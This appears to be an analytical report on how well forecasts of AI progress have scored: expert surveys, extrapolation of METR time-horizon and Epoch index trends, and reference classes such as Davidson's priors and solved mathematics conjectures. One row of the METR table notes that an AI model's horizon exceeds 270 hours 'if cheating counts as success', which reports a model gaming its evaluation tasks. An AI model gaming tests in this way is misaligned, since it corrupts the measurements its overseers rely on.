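The experts' probability that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium changed little at the top of the scale, from 32% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. The two groups of respondents were not identical, so the three-point difference may mean nothing. The small change suggests that most of the rise in the average came from people moving probability from the lower levels to level 8. Someone who had concluded that AI was less predictable than they had thought would have added probability at both ends of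 the scale.

Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. Of those who answered twice, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Some of them presumably had good reasons, but since these large changes nearly cancelled out, a lot of the movement was probably noise. That is a reason to shrink one member's answer toward the panel's average on a question like this.

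### How wording and pooling shape the survey's range

Part of the spread in the ESPAI comes from whether a question fixes the probabilities and asks for years, or fixes the years and asks for probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence in 2023, Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers imply these median waits:

| Form of the question | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 5 years | 20 years |
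| Fixed years | 10 years | 40 years |

The fixed-year wording doubled both waits. After the researchers fitted curves and averaged them, the wait for a 50% chance was 34 years with the fixed-year wording and 17 years with the other. They assigned the wordings at random, so the difference can't reflect what the two groups knew. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the survey's headline date moved between 2022 and 2023. That move was still real in the sense that even the later 2023 figure was earlier than the combined 2022 figure. The researchers don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

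The gap is even larger between two questions that should have nearly the same answer. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues estimate that wording shifts answers by 10 to 15 years within a single definition, and note that the choice of definition can shift them far more. Even an honest range from a respondent doesn't include how far their answer would have moved if the question had been put differently.

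The survey used a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to turn each respondent's three points into a full distribution. The curve can match two of the points exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the fit left out the third point entirely. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which removed nearly all of that person's doubt.

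Errors like that seem to have had little effect on the width of the published range. When Adamczewski refitted the data with curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The pooling method mattered much more. The survey averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski also tried the median. Suppose three experts give chances of 1%, 5% and 60% that something happens by 2040, and 30%, 90% and 95% that it happens by 2080. The average chance rises from 22% to 72% between those years, while the median rises from 5% to 90%. The median drops the minority at each end, so it makes the group look far more certain about when the event will happen.

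Adamczewski's preferred summary, which uses medians and combines the questions about tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original curve for tasks reached those probabilities in 2031 and 2110, so its range was 24 years wider and began 17 years earlier, which matters to anyone planning for early arrival. The difference reflects both the use of medians and the combining of questions, but his separate plots show that using medians narrowed the range on every question he tested. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and picked it partly because it is mathematically convenient.

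He has a stronger case for showing the disagreement. On his combined question, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048. The shaded band around the average curve in the survey's published graphs shows how precisely the average is known, so it gets thinner as more people respond. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

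### What widening can fix

The log score makes it possible to calculate how much a wider range is worth. For a quantity, the score depends on the probability density that the forecast gives to the outcome. If the forecast is a normal distribution on a log scale with standard deviation σ, and the outcome is a distance d from its centre, then apart from a constant the penalty is

**ln σ + d² / (2σ²)**

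The first term penalizes a wide range and the second penalizes a miss. The LEAP superforecasters' median for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours. If a hypothetical 90% range around that median were about 2 to 6 hours, σ would be about 1/3. If the outcome were then 10 hours, the distance d would be ln(10/3.5), or 1.05, which is 3.15 standard deviations from the median.

Doubling σ widens the 90% range to about 1.2 to 10.5 hours. The penalty for the miss falls from 4.96 to 1.24 and the penalty for width rises by ln 2, or 0.69, so the score improves by about 3.0 nats (the unit of the log score with natural logarithms). If the outcome had been exactly 3.5 hours, doubling σ would have worsened the score by 0.69 nats. The wider forecast scores better if the outcome is below 2.2 hours or above 5.5.

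Doubling the spread of a calibrated forecast would worsen its log score by 0.32 nats on average. Doubling improves the score when the typical miss, measured as a root mean square, is more than 1.36 times the stated standard deviation. Many of the ranges in this record were too narrow by that standard, including most of those on Dillon's numerical questions, but some, like Hypermind's second forecast for MATH, scored better because they were narrow.

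Widening the range also puts probability on impossible outcomes. The longest time horizon on record was 1.5 hours when LEAP opened the question, and the record can't get shorter, but the doubled distribution puts about 10% of its probability below 1.5 hours. A sensible forecaster would extend only the upper side of the range, but that also raises the average forecast.

Widening a forecast's range can't fully make up for a wrong centre. In the example, the best possible σ for an outcome of 10 hours is 1.05, which gives a 90% range from about 37 minutes to 20 hours. A forecast centred on 7 hours with the original narrow spread would score 1.1 nats better. It would also be more useful, since a range from half an hour to 20 hours is too wide to help a planner much.

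The same holds over many questions. Let b be the error that all the forecasts share and τ the standard deviation of the remaining scatter. The best range around the uncorrected centre has a variance of b² + τ², and its average penalty exceeds that of a correctly centred forecast by

**½ ln(1 + b² / τ²)**

If the shared error is twice the scatter, this comes to 0.8 nats per question, even after the best possible widening. If b is zero, it vanishes, and the forecasts need only widening. Dillon's 16 questions, with eight misses on each side, came close to this case. The Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were too low two years in a row, so they needed a higher centre as well as a wider range.

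## Would extending the trend have scored better?

Extending the trend of the previous year or so would have worked fairly well from early 2025 to mid-2026 on METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, two of the broadest measures of AI progress. Extending the longer historical trend would have predicted far too little progress. The published results for the trend algorithm in the 2022 tournament don't show how well it did on AI, because they don't separate AI from other subjects. Testing the method on AI alone requires choosing a quantity to follow, a scale to plot it on, and a period of past data to fit the trend to. Unless a source is named, the extrapolations below are this report's own calculations.

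### Choosing a quantity, a scale and a window

The choice of which quantity to forecast may matter most, because someone could extend METR's time-horizon trend perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much work AI does in a lab. METR's time horizon measures success on self-contained software tasks that a computer can grade. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

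The scale matters because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Suppose a benchmark has 100 software tasks, and its designers have timed people on each. Ten tasks take people less than 15 minutes, 30 take less than an hour, 75 less than four hours and 97 less than 16 hours. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an AI solves every task up to some length and none longer. The best AI scored 10% a year ago and the best AI today scores 30%, so the limit has gone from 15 minutes to one hour.

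| Scale | What repeats each year | Score in one year | Score in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 more points | 50% | 70% |
| Log odds | odds of success multiply by 3.9 | 62% | 86% |
| Log time | task length multiplies by 4 | 75% | 97% |

All three lines fit the history exactly. The line in percentage points passes 100% in its fourth year, while the line in log odds flattens as it nears 100%. The log-time line rises fastest here only because 45 of the 100 tasks take between one and four hours. If the tasks were spread evenly over the logarithm of their length, the log-time line would give the same forecasts as the line in percentage points until the tasks ran out.

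Tenfold increases in time horizon aren't all equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Growth sped up once AIs passed 30 minutes, although this difference in difficulty would have been a good reason to expect it to slow.

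The choice of window can change a forecast just as much. On FrontierMath, for example, scores reached 40.7% at the end of 2025, and the best score was 94% in September 2026. Straight lines that pass through the 40.7% score and start just before or just after o3's result at the end of 2024 give these forecasts for September 2026.

| Where the line starts | Percentage points | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
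| Just before o3, at 2% | 70% | 91% |
| Just after o3, at 24% | 53% | 55% |

One of these forecasts is very good, but picking it now would rely on hindsight. A fair backtest uses only the data available on the forecast date and chooses the window without knowing the outcome. At the end of 2025, o3's jump could have been part of a fast trend or a one-off, so both starting points were defensible. Someone who gave all four lines equal weight would have predicted 67%.

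### METR's time horizon

In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) reported that the 50% time horizon of the best AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They added that the trend might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but this estimate was based on only six models. A forecaster that spring could therefore have extended either the seven-month trend, which had the longer record, or the faster recent one.

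The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using four months for the fast one.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
| End of 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.9 hours | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.6 hours | 6 hours | about 12 hours |
| June 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4.1 hours | 14 hours | 11.3 hours, or over 270 if cheating counts as success |

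By the end of 2025, the slow trend's prediction was less than half the measured value. In February 2026 it was below 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The fast trend did much better, though its accuracy at the end of 2025 was partly luck. A doubling every five months would have given 3.4 hours and a doubling every three months 8.7 hours, and nobody could have told from the six models which of those rates was right.

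People's forecasts for the 80% time horizon roughly matched the same two rates. The LEAP experts' median for the end of 2026 implied a doubling about every seven months, and Todd's forecast implied one about every four. The experts' median amounted to a return to the pre-2024 trend, whether or not they reasoned that way.

### Revisions and very long tasks

A backtest on METR's current data favors the fast trend more than one on the data available at the time would, because METR has since changed its measurements. In early 2026, it moved to a larger set of tasks, version 1.1, which showed a faster trend than the old version. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite this as one reason they shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Their other reasons were that new models had kept up the fast trend and that they had looked more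 closely at the old data. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, which is almost five months of progress at a doubling every four months. An error like this barely affects the comparison of trends above, because it shifts the starting value and the later values together. It matters much more for predicting when AI will manage a week's work. The growth rate could still be wrong if the people timed on the harder tasks were more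 skilled, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

The harder problem is that the tasks are becoming too short to measure the best AIs. METR (2026) reported in February that the best AIs had nearly exhausted even the larger set of tasks. The fast trend passes 16 hours in July 2026, and METR considers its readings unreliable above that point. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on extra information from Anthropic. That judgement is reasonable, but it is a weak test of the trend, since a model well above the trend could have produced the same result.

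Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

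### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it is less limited by the ceiling of any single benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the speedup to April 2024 and found a similar rate after it, about 15 points a year, up from about 8.

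Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the change of slope more carefully. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a single straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity. They scored each curve on later data, mainly the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks). On the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single line did best and there was no sign of a speed-up.

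This method stops later data from influencing each fit, but it doesn't remove hindsight completely. The researchers chose their candidate curves in April 2026, knowing that reasoning models were important, which someone forecasting in late 2024 would have had to guess.

Progress in November 2026 was faster than Epoch AI's trend line, which was fitted to data from 1 September. The line gave about 168 for the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. That is six points above the line, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. The previous record, 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was much closer to the line. Bogaart et al. caution that Fable 5.2's score is one data point, though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined it at the top of the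 index within days.

Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index after fitting the line but before scoring Fable 5.2. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so it probably doesn't explain a six-point gap. The treatment of perfect scores is another possible source of error, and it matters most for the strongest models (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

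METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed suggests that the trend has broken again, although *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate's range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, suggests instead that progress sped up once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, each time by a factor of about two. On this reading, OpenAI set the industry's pace after the first change and Anthropic after the second. If so, Anthropic has doubled its own earlier rate, not the industry's 14 points a year, and the overall line should steepen by much less than a factor of two.

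Lifland and colleagues expect more than that. They extrapolated trends in several other quantities, including the productivity gains that staff report and the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic. Most of these extrapolations give 2027 as the date when AI can replace human AI researchers, and the latest date is mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the extrapolations depend on the same few months of data from one company.

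### Todd's halfway forecasts

Todd faced the same kind of choice in early 2025. He couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or return to the earlier average, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between the two. This is shrinkage with the slow trend as the anchor and a w of one half. The fast trend continued, and his forecasts were too low. On METR's measure, a growth rate halfway between the slow and fast trends would have given 3.3 hours for the end of 2025, about a third below the actual figure.

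Todd also blames his choice of scale. He hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Thinking in percentage points makes early progress on a hard benchmark look negligible. Both mistakes pushed his forecasts down. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. He says he had corrected both mistakes by then and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

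Another forecaster also hedged. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Its author thought that o3 might have been a one-time bump and forecast a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years, close to the midpoint of 135 and 210. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives a horizon of 4.1 hours at the end of 2025, compared with 4.8 hours if the horizon doubled every 135 days.

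The author also cut the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but raised it to just under 30% early the next year in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). By then, the author estimated that the doubling time in 2025 had been about three and a half months. The author also thought AI's 50% horizon was about 20 times as long on large programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks, when the author had expected it to be four times as long.

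Shrinking toward the slow trend was not always a mistake. The next table shows ECI forecasts for 9 June 2026, when the best score was 162. The slow forecasts start from the record score on the forecast date and rise at the rate at which non-reasoning models released by then had improved. The fast forecasts extend a line through the record-setting reasoning models released by then.

| Forecast date | Slow trend | Fast trend | Halfway |
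|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 151 | 177 | 164 |
| June 2025 | 154 | 163 | 158 |

In December 2024, only two reasoning models had set records, and a line through them rose 23 points a year. Extending it would have overshot by about 14 points, while the halfway forecast would have been almost right. By June 2025 there were five such models, and the line through them rose 14 points a year. Extending that line would have been nearly exact, while the halfway forecast would have missed by four points. The scores come from Epoch AI's 2026 data, so a forecaster at the time would have seen slightly different ones. Even so, the pattern fits the shrinkage formula. A slope fitted to only two models is very noisy, so w should start low and rise as more models arrive. Todd arguably kept w near one half for too long.

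If Todd thought the two trends equally likely, halfway between them was still a sensible best guess, and one bad result doesn't prove the odds were wrong. All his forecasts depended on the same question, so they were likely to miss in the same direction. But someone who gives even odds to 2.3 hours and 4.9 hours shouldn't have much confidence in 3.3. A distribution with a peak near each value would have described Todd's uncertainty better than a narrow one around the middle.

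### The case for slower growth

Some trends did slow down. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had raised the best score by almost 17 points, but all the models of 2025 together added only about nine more. The gain was also smaller in log odds, at 0.51 for the whole year against 0.73 for o3, so the ceiling at 100% doesn't fully explain the slowdown. MATH is another example, since Steinhardt's 2022 estimate that allowed for a slowdown came much closer to the next year's result than the one that extended the recent rate.

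Evidence for a slowdown also looked stronger at the time than it does now. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that the model's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous record of 20. One reply called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve in AI 2027, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. The reply was right, because the record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. But the slower trend was also wrong, since doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would have given just under an hour by then.

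Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. Once an AI has solved most of the tasks, its score can't rise much further, however much its abilities improve. A forecaster should expect slower growth in that score but shouldn't conclude that AI progress itself will slow. The trend in time horizons has no such ceiling in principle, and METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. The trend could still level off, but the start of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so we can't yet tell from the data where that would happen.

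Computing power is a better reason to expect slower progress in AI itself. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a gap between generations of chips. Redwood's 2025 essay predicted that growth in computing power would start slowing around 2029. But capabilities don't closely track computing power. The ECI rose faster after 2024 than before, even though growth in new capacity had slowed.

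Part of the reason may be that labs put much more of their computing capacity into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A lab can increase this use very quickly while it is a small share of total capacity, but once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. If this explanation is right, progress should return to a slower rate at some point, though we can't tell from this when. It might not slow if AI now speeds up AI research enough to make up the difference.

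Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and the measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Redwood's 2026 essay estimates that AI's judgement in less checkable areas may be improving two to three times more slowly than its overall abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. The fast trend in benchmark scores is therefore a poor anchor for forecasts about less checkable work, and the slower-improving skills haven't been tracked for long enough to provide a better one.

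## Would starting from a reference class have scored better?

When there is no good trend to extend, a forecaster can start from a reference class and ask how similar cases turned out. This works well for estimating the cost of a railway, but it has worked much less well for AI. The only class with a clear score so far is the rate at which people solve famous mathematics problems, and a forecast based on it would have missed the results of 2026 by a factor of about a hundred. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that start from the history of ambitious research depend mostly on an input that nobody can measure.

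### Where the outside view works

An inside-view forecast is based on the details of the case at hand, while an outside-view forecast is based mainly on what happened in comparable cases. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a team that made its own forecast for a project and then asked a curriculum expert how similar projects had gone. The forecast based on the expert's answer was much more accurate.

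In reference-class forecasting, planners collect completed projects of the same type, work out how far each one overran its budget, and adjust their own estimate to match. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* cites average overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. A rail line budgeted at $4 billion should therefore cost about $5.8 billion. Planners traditionally add a fixed contingency instead, often 10% according to *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. That would give an estimate of only $4.4 billion.

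Multiplying every rail budget by 1.45 corrects a bias that runs in the same direction in all the forecasts, as the intercept does in Mincer and Zarnowitz's method, but it isn't shrinkage. The full procedure in *Survival of the Unfittest* also shrinks the planner's forecast toward the reference-class average and widens its range, much as Kahneman and Tversky advised.

Reference class forecasting has a good record. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with the most common traditional techniques on data from real projects, and it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. Kahneman called using it "the single most important piece of advice" for more accurate forecasting. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a study of how one megaproject's budget came about, argues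 that attempts to remove bias from cost estimates are futile. That objection concerns how organisations produce budgets and doesn't change the size of the average overrun.

Construction suits the method because planners can easily find many similar past projects, such as rail lines, and next year's projects will probably overrun for the same reasons as last year's. But planners must finish by judging whether the new project is riskier or safer than the class, and the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that optimism may return at this step unless they have objective evidence. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also concedes that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent.

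Some AI forecasts come close to meeting these conditions. Steinhardt's 2022 estimate for MATH that assumed a slowdown based on other benchmarks was close to the result. But he had several earlier benchmarks to compare and was forecasting only a year ahead, while people forecasting AGI have no earlier AGIs to use as a reference class.

### Ambitious research goals

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2036 should be given by someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI doesn't exist yet. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

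The simplest version treats each year of research as a trial that succeeds with the same unknown probability p. A beta distribution describes the initial beliefs about p, with a density proportional to

p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(f − 1)

The numbers v and f act like successes and failures that the forecaster imagines having seen before the research began. The chance that the first trial succeeds is v / (v + f). Call this 1/N, so that v + f = vN. Each real failure then multiplies the density by (1 − p), which adds 1 to f. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

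**v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)**

Davidson mostly sets v to 1. The chance of failing in all of the next m trials is then

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of at least one success is

**m / (N + n + m − 1)**

AGI did not arrive in the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, and 16 more years remained until the end of 2036. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for estimating the chance of an event from its record, amounts to setting N to 2. That gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But it implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Davidson therefore prefers a much lower first-trial probability, around 1/300, which gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

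| First-trial probability | Years of research needed for a 50% chance, as seen from 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 | 0.5% |

The history of technology gives only a rough estimate of this number. Davidson lists 11 major achievements that scientific fields had been working toward, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, Davidson assumes a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to about 1/300. Another class, technologies that transformed work and society, suggests a figure below 1/130, but it has just two examples. Davidson calls these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from these by a factor of three or more in either direction.

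The definition of a trial matters almost as much. Davidson defines a trial as a year in some calculations, and in others as a percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
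| Growth in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting trials by growth in computing power gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036 than counting them by calendar years, because Davidson expected computing power to grow quickly. Suppose computing power had doubled 20 times by 2020 and would double ten more times by 2036. Those 16 years would add half as many trials as there had been so far, compared with only a quarter as many if trials were counted by calendar years.

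Davidson chose weights by intuition, giving 30% to each way of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible. The overall estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

The formula is most useful for showing what other forecasts assume. Decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI, since 64 failed years lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must therefore be relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. If trials are calendar years since 1956 and v is 1, no first-trial probability gives more than a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, so a forecaster who thinks it is 50% likely needs some other evidence, such as what AI can already do.

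Davidson deliberately left that evidence out and meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to update. The omission matters much more now than it did in 2021. If AGI doesn't exist at the end of 2026, the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. It counts the years since 2020 as six more failures, regardless of what AI has learned to do in that time.

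### Earlier predictions of human-level AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the early predictions were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI and reduced each of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI to a single year. About a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been set just as far ahead as the rest.

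Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used to identify experts recorded how each prediction was made, and that five people were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by group, he found that 54% of those from people working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 47% from futurists. The groups were small, but it is no longer fair to cite this dataset as proof that expertise is worthless.

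The 15 failures are little evidence about the predictions still open, because until human-level AI arrives, every prediction that has come due must have been too early. Suppose that every year since 1956 somebody has predicted human-level AI in exactly 20 years, and that it will arrive in 2040. The prediction made in 2020 is then exactly right, but in 2026 every prediction that has come due is wrong. The record in 2026 would be the same if human-level AI were going to arrive in 2400.

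We also can't calculate a correction from the record of past AI predictions. Once a rail project is finished, we know its final cost and can say that it overran by, for example, 45%. But we know only that a 1970 prediction of AI by 1990 was at least 36 years too early, because the predicted AI hasn't arrived yet.

The failures do show that many of these dates contained little information. If people in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all said "about 20 years", they can't all have been right about the same event. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that forecasters should greatly increase the uncertainty in any such date. That is a good reason to widen the range around today's forecasts, but not to add 20 years to them, although people often use the early failures that way.

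Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis. They took its age as a hint that a solution probably wasn't close, and thought any forecast would need very wide error bars; the proof came 14 years later.

### Famous mathematics problems

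Mathematics, unlike AGI, has a long list of completed cases. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved. The share still unsolved fell exponentially with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture had about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year. Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures better if they were solved, and that especially hard ones may be more famous. Davidson used mathematical conjectures as one of the four reference classes for AGI, and thought this class had the best data but the least relevance.

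Starting from a reference class in which 0.3% of open problems are solved every six months, a forecaster would expect about 0.3 solutions among 100 famous ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record was four in a year. Giving each problem a 0.3% chance would have earned a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance.

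The base rate had looked fine until then. Bergal's half-life implies that about 18 of 100 problems open in 1992 would be solved by the end of 2025, and djbinder found fewer than 32 solutions over those years. The only signs that the base rate was about to fail came from outside the reference class, such as AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

Solving a famous problem used to take a mathematician with the right idea and several years to spare. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them, 63% of which were full solutions. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech et al. price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, 4,000 problems would yield about 24 solutions annually, and OpenAI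 published roughly ten times that many in one day.

AI also did more than refute claims with single counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of humans' results over the past decade.

Adding the new cases to the old ones would not have fixed the base rate. Suppose 18 of the 100 problems were solved between 1992 and 2025, as Bergal's half-life implies, and 32 more in the six months after that. Pooling the two periods gives 50 solutions in about 3,100 problem-years, where one problem open for one year counts as one. The pooled rate is only 1.6% a year, or less than one solution among the 50 remaining problems in the following six months, because it mostly reflects the 34 slow years. A forecast of another 32 could easily be wrong too, since the remaining problems may be the hardest.

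A rate per serious attempt might have given a better forecast than a rate per year, because the number of attempts grew so quickly. Davidson's use of computing power follows similar reasoning. But a forecaster in 2024 would still have had to guess how many attempts AI would make and how good they would be, so most of the forecast would have come from the inside view.

### Choosing a class

AGI fits several reference classes with different base rates, and there is no statistical rule for choosing the right one. It can be classed as an ambitious research goal, as a technology that would transform work (a change people have repeatedly predicted too early), or as the product of an industry whose benchmark scores have mostly beaten forecasts since 2021. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

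The difficulty remains even within mathematics. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of these problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although some had been solved years earlier without the site recording it. A forecaster who used that count as a base rate for famous conjectures would expect far too many solutions.

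Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject reference classes for catastrophic AI risk altogether. The usual reply is that a forecaster who names no class has still chosen one implicitly. Suppose someone says that AGI is unprecedented and gives it a 2% chance by 2036. That forecast implies a first-trial probability of about 1/720 in the calendar-year formula. The forecaster may not believe that AGI was likely to need seven centuries of research, but they can't check this until someone works out the number. The no-change forecast in the 2022 tournament also used an implicit class of quantities that barely change in a few years.

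That reply is right about probabilities, but it doesn't show that any available reference class is good. In 2025, a vague feeling that AI was about to change mathematics would have been a better guide than a calculated half-life of 117 years. Davidson deals with this by using several classes, weighting them by relevance and showing how much the result varies. This is sensible, though for AGI the result ranges from 1% to 18%.

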